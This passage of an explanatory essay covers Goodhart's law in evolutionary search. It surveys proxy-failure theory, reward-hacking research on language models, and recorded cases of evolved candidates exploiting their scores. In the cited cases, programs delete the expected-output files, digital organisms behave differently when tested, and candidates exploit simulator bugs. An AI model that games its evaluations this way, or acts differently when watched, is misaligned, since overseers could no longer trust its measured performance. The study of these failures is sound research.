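|---|---|---|---|
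| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 23% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 64% | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 98% | 6.0 | −1.9 |

The score and the property rise together for six generations. The property then collapses while the score keeps rising. Similar curves appear in reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's rule for choosing actions so that the agent earns more of a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell suddenly.

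*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) analyses the closely related practice of drawing several answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. With this method, the chance of selecting a rare exploit depends on how common it is and how many answers the system draws. Evolution adds a further risk, because mutation can produce exploits absent from the first population. Mutation can also break existing exploits or produce honest candidates that score above 6, so the table shows what can happen but doesn't predict how soon it would happen in a real run.

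### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its relationship with the goal. The distinction is useful here because each way depends on different conditions.

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect measure. Candidates with very high scores tend to have both a high value of the property and an error that raises their score, so the property is lower than the score suggests. This is the gap of 0.53 in the first example. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule. *Embedded Agency* is right about estimating the winner's property, and Manheim and Garrabrant are right about choosing parents. The experimenter can correct her estimate of the winner by multiplying its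 score by 0.7, but doing so for every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged, so she breeds from the same parents. The correction can change her choice only if some scores are more reliable than others, for example if some networks had ten trials and others had one.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the population to a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. The measure may rest on a model that was only approximately right for ordinary cases, or the underlying process may differ at the extremes. Their example of a faulty measurement is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond the speed it was built for. The 100 exploits are a case of extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond the data and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.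 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where strong optimisation produces outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on.

These two variants carry over to evolution directly. They require only selection, and Manheim and Garrabrant name evolutionary selection as one form of it.

Causal Goodhart requires the experimenter to intervene. Suppose she finds that networks with more internal loops remember better, so she adds loops to every network by hand. Memory may not improve, because the added loops may do nothing useful. Changing a common cause of both measures, or a step that links one to the other, also stops the old correlation from being a guide. Selection among existing candidates doesn't have this effect, though it can make a correlation with no causal basis fail in the first two ways.

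Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that responds to the measure in pursuit of its own goals. In the standard example, which may be untrue, colonial officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Mutation has no goals and no information about how candidates are scored, so a small evolved network can exploit its fitness function without being an adversary. The term applies when candidates can model their evaluator and act on what they learn, as some agents built from language models might.

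### When the errors have heavy tails

If a candidate's score is the target property plus an independent error, the size of rare errors can determine whether strong selection works, even when no candidate deliberately games the score. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. A normal error exceeds 2 standard deviations about 2.3% of the time and 4 standard deviations about 0.003% of the time. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, it falls only from 12.5% at x = 2 to 1.6% at x = 4.

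*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. Both assume that the score's error is statistically independent of the target property.

In the heavy-tailed case, as the threshold rises, the average value of the property among candidates above it falls back to the population average, so extreme selection ends up no better than choosing at random. This result requires the property to have a finite average and a tail sufficiently lighter than the error's. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, which means that when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them almost certainly accounts for most of it.

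In the light-tailed case, the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 must become negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t, as t grows. A normally distributed error meets this condition. If the property has a finite average and no upper limit, its average among candidates scoring above the threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises. Real networks have limited memory, so their average memory would approach the maximum instead.

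With a normally distributed property and the 1/x³ errors (none below 1), keeping roughly the top 10% of candidates gives an average property value of about 1.3. Keeping the top 0.1% gives about 0.3, and keeping one in a million gives about 0.03. The average falls because scores above some point nearly always result from very large errors, which are no evidence about the property.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The heavy-tailed example is weak because the property returns to average. The example with the 100 exploits is strong. Its errors were not independent of the property, since the candidates with the largest errors also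 had some of the worst values of the property.

Independence between a score's error and the target property is a demanding assumption, and a score can be right on average without meeting it. Kwa and colleagues describe a property that follows a standard normal distribution and a score that is exact except for candidates between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of the property and have light tails, but at a high threshold nearly every winner is a candidate from this middle range with a large positive error. They say the winners' average property approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It approaches 1, because candidates near 1 need the smallest errors to pass, but in either case the average stays bounded.

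Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two of the learned models that developers use to reward language models, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. But earlier experiments had found that over-optimising such models lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and quality were dependent, rather than because of heavy tails, though they allow that a more thorough search might find heavy tails.

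The threshold theorems apply well to evolutionary algorithms that use truncation selection, which keeps every candidate above a threshold. But they describe a single round of selection from a fixed distribution as the threshold rises without bound, and a population of a few hundred never reaches that limit. The main theorems of *Catastrophic Goodhart* concern a penalty in language-model training that grows as the model's behaviour drifts from its starting point. A standard evolutionary algorithm has no such penalty, so those results apply only if someone adds one.

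Kwa and colleagues mention a bounded reward as a way to prevent the failure in reinforcement learning, where the size of a reward matters. Under tournament selection, compressing fitness scores into a fixed range has no effect if it preserves their order. A hard ceiling does have an effect, because it creates ties. If every score above 3 counts as 3, a candidate that scores 6 through an exploit has no advantage over one that scores 3.5 legitimately.

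### Proxies that can't be exploited

Skalse and colleagues study whether there are proxies that never rank candidates in the wrong order. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may fail to distinguish policies that differ in true reward.

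One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points to the owner.

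This depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it uncleaned. Suppose it can also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the first proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so selecting on the proxy now favors the worse robot.

The main theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which each reward depends only on the current state and action and a policy's value is its expected total reward. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that around some policy every small change in the action probabilities is also available. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of all nearly optimal ones. A proxy reward is then unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the set exactly as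 the target reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The result reverses for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, just before their order would flip. It therefore gives little help to someone who can't write down the true reward.

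The definition applies to evolution unchanged, with candidates in place of policies. The food count is hackable as a measure of memory, since it ranks E above D. The theorems apply only in part. They cover scores that add up rewards over time, and a target such as consciousness may not be a reward function of behaviour. A small network can't produce every small change in behaviour, so its possible policies may contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that such infinite sets sometimes allow unhackable proxies and sometimes don't. Deterministic networks whose connection strengths have limited precision form a finite set, so the more hopeful theorem applies to them, though the proxy is still hard to find.

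Hackability is also a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.7, the score puts about 25% of random pairs in the wrong order, yet selecting on it works at every intensity. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker standard could count misordered pairs. However, the 100 exploits raise the share of misordered pairs by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so the number of these pairs matters less than whether they include the candidates at the top.

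*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls unhackability too restrictive and argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a threshold for failure. Their definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. For an evolutionary experiment, the natural reference is the unselected population. By this standard, the normal example passes at every selection intensity, but the population with 100 exploits fails because its highest scorers have a target property of −2, below the average of about 0. The experimenter can estimate the correlation from a random sample before she starts, but to test for hackability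 she has to measure the target property in the highest-scoring candidates.

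## Recorded cases of candidates exploiting their fitness function

The 100 exploits that took over the population in the last example are invented, but real experiments have produced many others. For years researchers shared these stories only by word of mouth, because they saw a run that went wrong as an obstacle to the paper they wanted to write. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected and checked first-hand accounts in *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2020), which first appeared as a preprint in 2018. As far as they knew, it was the first such collection.

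Lehman and colleagues sort their stories by the kind of surprise. For someone designing a score, it is more useful to sort them by which part of the evaluation let candidates score well without having the target property, because that part needs the repair. Sometimes the score omits a condition that the experimenter took for granted, or its tests check only part of the task. In other cases the score is reasonable, but the simulator computes something false or the test conditions contain an unintended pattern.

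### Conditions missing from the score

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved the bodies and neural networks of simulated block creatures together. He wanted the land creatures to move actively, such as by walking or crawling, and scored their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The first runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a uniform tower topples, its centre lands half the tower's height away from where it started, so a taller tower scores higher without moving a joint. Some creatures added a somersault and got further. Sims kept speed as the score but first ran the simulation without friction or muscle force, and began measuring only once the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest point.

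Krčah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. The creatures were usually about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, such a creature scores 14.5 cm, while a motionless column 30 cm tall scores 15 cm. Some runs did produce motionless towers. Krčah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, which a standing tower can't raise, but this change led to a second exploit.

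Some of the new scores were almost ten times higher. When Krčah watched the creatures, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. His new score measured the height of the block that started lowest, but that block is the creature's underside only while the creature stays upright. Sims had measured the height of whichever part was lowest at the time, so a creature that landed on its head would get almost nothing for its raised foot.

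Krčah's repair excluded the towers, the one exploit he had seen, but selection then acted on everything the new rule still allowed.

The missing condition is often one so obvious that an expert would not think to write it down. Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary search had identified as probably the best. The evolved system met the formal specifications, but these set no limit on thickness, and one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

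Schoenauer and his co-workers had a similar experience when they tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each proposed layout with a standard geological criterion based on how the waves align. The winning layouts scored very well, but an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with even a little experience of seismic data would accept. Geologists had presumably found the criterion reliable because they applied it to layouts that already looked plausible. Evolution produced layouts far outside that range, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

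### Tests that check part of the task

GenProg uses evolution to repair programs. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests, and GenProg breeds from the altered versions that pass the most tests. The goal is a working program, and how well the test results measure that depends on how much of the program's intended behavior the tests cover.

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed every test because it contains no numbers out of order. A complete test would also have checked that the output held the same numbers as the input. The test writer had in mind the mistakes human programmers make when trying to sort, which rarely include returning an empty list.

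In another experiment, the score was the difference between a program's output and the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were visibly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the scoring code reported a perfect match for that program and all the others. Because they all got the same score, selection didn't favour the program that had deleted the files.

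A third project limited processor time to stop runaway computations. GenProg then produced useless programs that slept forever, which met the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that in all three projects, rewriting the score or forbidding certain operations eventually led to programs that worked.

### Errors in the simulator

Feldt (1998) evolved controllers for the equipment that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable, and the controller sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop and gave better scores for lower stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

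He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its last digit. The evolved controllers applied enough force to kill a real pilot, but the simulator's calculation rolled over and sometimes recorded no force at all. The score was right to reward low stress, so it was the simulator's arithmetic that needed fixing.

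Feldt wanted to evolve many different versions of the same controller, so that if one failed on an input, others could still handle it correctly. He developed eighty and tested them on 10,000 cases. Using many cases helps guard against a controller that does well by luck, but not against an error like the overflow if every case passes through the same calculation.

Several other stories have the same structure.

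| Intended result | Score | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming (Sims) | Speed through the water | Creatures that twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's step-by-step approximation of motion added up to free thrust | More accurate calculation of motion |
| Jumping (Sims) | Height | Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision error and threw them into the air | Corrected collision code |
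| Soft robots that travel (Cheney and colleagues) | Movement over the ground | Bodies of very few cells, for which the simulator took long time steps. The cells sank into the floor between steps, and the correction pushed them up and along | More damping at the ground, a larger minimum body and a changed time step |
| A new low-energy structure of carbon atoms (Punch and physicists) | Energy, according to the physicists' model | All the atoms at the same point in space | A ban on overlapping atoms. The next result broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration |
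| Good play at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board (a class at UT Austin) | Games won | A first move so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory trying to enlarge the board | None recorded |
| Good play at the Atari game Q*bert (University of Freiburg) | Points in the game | Play that triggered either of two bugs and collected points without finishing the game | None recorded |

Several of the bugs that candidates exploited were new to the researchers. One of the two Q*bert bugs was already known. The other left the platforms blinking after the first level while the points kept climbing, and exploiting it raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about this bug even after decades of play. Simulated robots in the video game NERO wiggled up vertical walls, which revealed a little-known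 bug in a commercial game engine. Feldt went on to propose using evolution to look for bugs and unusual behaviour in software, and his papers helped to start the field of search-based software engineering.

Evolution can also hide a bug by working around it. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target point when the search began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks still reached the target, so the final scores alone might not have revealed the bug. They turned the elbow slowly away and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round.

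A ready-made physics engine may be accurate enough for the ordinary motion it was built for and still contain errors that candidates can evolve to exploit. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with off-the-shelf physics engines and discussed the engines' deficiencies in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* (2001).

### Patterns in the test conditions

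Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learn during their lifetime. They presented each simulated agent with a series of nutritious and poisonous objects, and rewarded it for eating the nutritious ones and avoiding the poisonous ones. They randomly changed which objects were poisonous every generation, so a network could not inherit the knowledge of which ones to eat. Scoring well therefore seemed to require trying an object, remembering what happened and recognising the object next time.

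The best networks had almost no connections and did not use most of their senses. They did well without seeing what they were eating because the researchers had always alternated food and poison. A network could be right every time by reversing its response to its most recent reward, eating one item and leaving the next. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the order. With equal numbers of food and poison in random order, a network that alternates gets about half of its choices right.

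This case matters more for evolving minds than the falling towers do, because the target was a cognitive ability. Anyone who watches a video of a tower can see that it isn't walking, but the alternating networks made the same choices as a perfect learner. The exploit was visible in their wiring, which happened to be simple enough to read. Erasing a network's memory, the check suggested earlier for the arena, would probably have missed the problem. An alternating network has to remember the outcome of the last item, so erasure would have lowered its score and made it look like a learner. Blocking its view of the objects would have worked better, since only a network that recognises poison needs to see it.

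Charles Ofria's experiment used digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves inside a computer. They had no explicit score, but organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria was studying how organisms become robust to high mutation rates, and he wanted to keep improvements in copying speed from interfering. After each mutation, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, he deleted it. This should have prevented copying rates in the main population from ever rising.

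Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started rising. Ofria found that he had been giving organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. They didn't need to be aware of being tested, because the test removed fast-copying mutants unless they had code that halted on those inputs.

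Ofria changed the test inputs to follow the same random distribution as in the main environment. Copying rates still rose, but more slowly. The organisms now performed the useful tasks at random, only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow enough to pass the test, and afterwards it benefited from the tasks in half its runs. Testing each mutant ten times would cut that organism's chance of passing to about 0.1%. An organism that performed the tasks 5% of the time would still pass all ten tests about 60% of the time, though with a smaller advantage. Ofria finally stopped testing in isolation and instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment, removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

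Because the test decided which organisms lived, it was itself a form of selection, though it was intended as a filter applied before evolution. It favoured any behaviour that passed, including behaviour that appeared only during the test. Making the test resemble the real environment stopped the organisms from telling the two apart, but a random strategy that didn't need to do so then did well.

Candidates can exploit physical hardware as well as simulators. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on quirks in the manufacture of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because those parts had influenced the circuit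 electromagnetically. He had scored circuits only on that chip and at that temperature. Scoring them on several chips at several temperatures would have selected for a circuit that worked more widely.

### Selection for surviving mutation

Some features spread because they protect a high score from mutation, without raising it. Researchers who evolved computer programs noticed that the programs kept growing until the search became very slow, and that much of the code had no effect. Suppose every copy of a program gets one random change. If the program has 10 instructions and all of them matter, every change hits something important. With 90 useless instructions added, only one change in ten does. The longer program scores no higher than the short one, but its offspring are more likely to keep its score. In the Price equation, this advantage appears in the second term, which covers the difference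 between parents and offspring.

When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, expecting better results, the organisms evolved to have no mutations at all. Most mutations are harmful, so eliminating them gave an immediate advantage. But it also stopped further evolution, because mutations that affect behaviour are the only source of improvement.

### From anecdotes to rates

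One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of exploit exists. The collection is good evidence because it relies on first-hand accounts and covers many kinds of system. It also shows that even competent experimenters can't expect to foresee every exploit, since most of these experimenters were experts in this kind of work.

Collections of anecdotes like this one can't be used to estimate how often exploits happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from some 90 submissions for being surprising and worth telling, and grouped them under 27 headings. Only 11 of the headings concern misjudged scores or bugs, while the rest describe unexpected but legitimate solutions and parallels with biology.

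The collection could overstate or understate how common exploits are. A call for surprising stories attracts researchers who have one, which makes exploits look common. But the collection could include only exploits that somebody noticed, usually because a score was suspiciously good or the winning candidate was obviously absurd. Exploits that produced believable scores and behaviour would have been published as successes. Scientific papers also tend to report the final experiment as if it had been the only one, which hides earlier repairs.

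A solution that looks like an exploit can turn out to be correct. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a problem in which a program has to pass on the right one of several input signals, and the solutions seemed to have too few rules to be correct. He assumed that the evaluator had a bug and tested a solution on every possible input. It passed every test because it made legitimate use of the order in which the system applied its rules. He could confirm this only because the problem had a finite number of possible inputs.

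Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and diversity of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they report that experienced researchers regard this as common knowledge. They may well be right, but their 32 stories were selected, and would look much the same whether one experiment in five had gone wrong or one in five hundred. They propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but point out that this would also depend on what researchers say about themselves.

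Program repair comes closer to a systematic count, because anyone can check a repaired program against tests that the repair tool never used. GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs, at a cost of $8 each. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones, which a figure like this can group together. A patch is plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, but it is correct only if it repairs the fault.

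Patches from GenProg and a similar tool are unlikely to increase the share of independent tests that a program passes. When the program already passes most tests, their patches are about as likely to break one as to fix one. Checks against formal specifications, which state what a program must do for every input, give a similar result for GenProg and three other tools. In the cases studied, the tools were significantly more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence of a repair, and these results come from whole sets of bugs that were not chosen for being striking examples.

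These figures don't measure deliberate-looking tricks like the empty list. Most false repairs are probably more ordinary, such as a patch that handles the tested inputs but damages something else. The problem isn't peculiar to evolution. Novice programmers also write fixes that pass the tests they are given and fail others, and the tools did no worse than the novices. Patches were better when the tests used during the search covered more of the program. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective on GenProg by its creators, who value it mainly as an existence proof that a program can automatically generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. The counts don't contradict that claim, since it doesn't depend on how many of the patches were good.

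## When an accurate score still misdirects the search

A score can fail even when no candidate exploits it. Suppose it ranks finished solutions correctly, so the highest possible score belongs to the candidate the experimenter wants. Evolution still has to reach that candidate through a long series of intermediate forms, and the same score determines which of those reproduce. Selection removes the forms that lead to a solution if they score worse than forms that don't.

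In a deceptive landscape, following higher scores leads away from the best solutions. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like the opposite of progress.

### A dead end close to the goal

Lehman and Stanley's main example is a robot that must get through a maze. Its score depends on how close it is to the goal when time runs out. Only a robot at the goal gets the top score, so the score has no loophole to exploit.

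A small invented maze, measured in metres, has its start at (0, 0) and its goal at (10, 0). A corridor runs from the start straight towards the goal but stops at a wall at (8, 0). The only route to the goal first leads away from it, to a bend at (−3, 4), and then passes bends at (3, 8) and (10, 6). The score is 20 minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The last column of the table belongs to a different method, explained below.

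| Robot | Where it stops | Distance to goal | Score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (8, 0), end of the corridor | 2 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Q | (7, 0), in the corridor | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| R | (6, 0), in the corridor | 4 | 16 | 2.5 |
| S | (0, 0), the start | 10 | 10 | 30.5 |
| T | (−3, 4), first bend of the open route | 13.6 | 6.4 | 61 |

T is the only robot on the open route, and it has the lowest score, below even the robot that never moved. When tournaments of two decide which robots become parents, T is chosen 4% of the time and P 36%. T's descendants would still score below P at the second bend, which is 10.6 metres from the goal, and at the third, which is 6 metres from it. They would outscore P only in the last two metres.

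Measuring the distance more precisely or averaging over more trials would not help, because the distances are already right. The search is misdirected because selection also treats a shorter distance as a sign that a candidate is fewer mutations from a solution. Lehman and Stanley cite a proposal by Jones and Forrest to judge a problem's difficulty by how well fitness tracks the real distance to the goal. By that measure this problem is hard, because fitness is a poor guide to how many mutations remain.

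The experimenter could repair this score by measuring walking distance. T has 20.5 metres left to walk and P has 33.5, so T would win. But she can do this only because she has a map of the maze. Nobody has a map of the steps that lead to memory. A network with half a memory might keep returning to roughly the right place, find nothing there and eat less than a network that follows the wall. (Some researchers hope that adding a neuro-correlate to the score will help a population across such valleys.)

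### Selecting for new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley's answer is novelty search, which ignores the score and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

1. The experimenter chooses a behaviour descriptor. In the maze it is the robot's final position.
2. She chooses a way to measure the distance between two descriptors, here the square of the straight-line distance.
3. For each robot, the algorithm finds the k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. The robot's novelty is its average distance to them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour.
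4. A robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive.
5. The algorithm picks parents by novelty, just as it would by fitness. It stops when a robot reaches the goal.

The novelty figures in the table use k = 2 and an empty archive. P's nearest neighbours are Q and R, at squared distances of 1 and 4, so its novelty is the mean, 2.5. T's are S and R, at 25 and 97, which gives a mean of 61. T now has the best chance of becoming a parent. Once several robots have stopped near the first bend, stopping there is no longer new, and robots that go further have the advantage. The archive records places the population has left. Without it, the dead end would count as new again as soon as robots no longer stopped there.

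Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots that had six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. They evolved the robots' neural networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They kept NEAT's settings the same and changed only the rule for scoring robots. As a control, they gave every robot a random score in some runs.

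| Maze | Solved with novelty | Solved with distance to goal | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the distance score about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. The paper gives 3 successes for the distance score in this maze, but a later passage gives 4. The algorithm could solve the hard maze, since it did so almost every time with a different score.

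A second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Walkers evolved by novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for those scored on distance. Early in the search, falling as far forward as possible is an obvious way to gain distance, and over 40% of the distance-scored runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

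Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". Without obstacles, distance to the goal would be an excellent guide. They also note that novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has been found. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment, selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones.

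Novelty search still depends on someone recognising success in step 5. That is easy in a maze, but an experimenter looking for memory could evolve a network that has it and never notice. She therefore needs a good test for memory, whether or not she uses it to select candidates.

### Aiming at pictures that people had already found

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, looked for deception in a problem that nobody had designed to be deceptive. Picbreeder is a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like from 15 candidates. They can publish their results for other users to evolve further. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its shade of grey.

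Woolley and Stanley used six of these pictures as targets for separate automatic searches. The searches used Picbreeder's own algorithm and type of network, so they could in principle produce every target. The score measured how closely a candidate matched the target's shades and the changes between neighbouring pixels. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150.

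| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none |

A full run scored 4.5 million candidates. The line of pictures that led to the Skull on Picbreeder took 74 generations of 15, or 1,110 candidates. (This leaves out everything else that users evolved, most of which led to no skull.)

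Woolley and Stanley tested whether the scoring formula was at fault by giving the search the correct wiring for the Simple picture, so that it only had to adjust five connection strengths, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They think the other searches failed because a picture's ancestors don't look like it. The Skull's ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which users had picked because they found them appealing. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have given these ancestors even lower scores.

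Even the successful runs produced larger networks than the originals, with more than three times as many connections for the two simplest pictures. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because the score rewards small local improvements, each of which adds a little structure, so the network ends up as a collection of patches. On Picbreeder, a user could select a general feature such as symmetry early on, and later pictures would build on it.

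The study has a serious limitation. Woolley and Stanley chose targets that people had already stumbled on, and any one outcome of a long chain of accidents is hard to get a second time. They acknowledge that NEAT had found the Skull only once and that a person trying to re-evolve it from scratch would almost certainly fail. They reply that Picbreeder should get credit for regularly producing interesting pictures, whichever ones those are. That is reasonable for a website about pictures, but it is less help to someone who wants to evolve memory in particular. However, many different networks could have a memory, so that target is much larger than a single image.

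The results are therefore good evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a poor guide to the steps that lead to it. They are weaker evidence for searching without any goal, because although Picbreeder had no common objective, people chose every parent image, and people are good at noticing symmetry and faces.

### Keeping the best candidate of each type

MAP-Elites keeps the fitness function but limits which candidates compete with each other. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes it as a way to find the best solution at every point of a map whose axes the user chooses. For example, the user might search for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight.

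The algorithm divides the map into cells and places some random candidates in the cells that match their features. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the candidate there, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy belongs in the cell that matches its own features, which may not be its parent's. If that cell is empty, the copy fills it; otherwise, the copy replaces the current occupant only if it performs better. The algorithm keeps selecting, copying, and placing candidates this way until the computing budget runs out.

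In the arena, the experimenter could score networks on food and use the number of returns to earlier food sites as the only axis. E, with ten items and no returns, takes the first cell. F, with six items and one return, takes the next, and D, with four items and three returns, takes another. All three survive and are equally likely to be picked as a parent. F has to beat only other networks that make one return, whereas no weighted sum of food and returns could rank it first. The experimenter also doesn't have to decide how much food a return is worth.

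Mouret and Clune give a similar reason for trying MAP-Elites on soft robots. Earlier experiments had rarely produced robots with much of a stiff, bone-like material. A reward for using it might have produced robots with far too much, and nobody knew how much was right. MAP-Elites can show the best robot for each amount of the material.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on networks that had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The map's axes were the total cost of a network's connections and how far the network divided into modules. Over 20 runs with equal numbers of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more of the map than a standard evolutionary algorithm. It also found better single networks, even though the standard algorithm was designed only to find the best one. Mouret and Clune suggest that the problem is deceptive and that the variety of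 candidates helped. When they traced the ancestry of four of the winners, the lines often passed through distant parts of the map that a search confined to one region would have missed. They call their data preliminary, but cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches aimed at one cell at a time.

*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) notes that MAP-Elites needs a large number of fitness evaluations, which is a problem if each one requires a slow simulation. MAP-Elites also doesn't protect against exploits, because a candidate that exploits the score can take over a cell as easily as one that does the task as intended.

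### The behaviour descriptor is also a chosen measure

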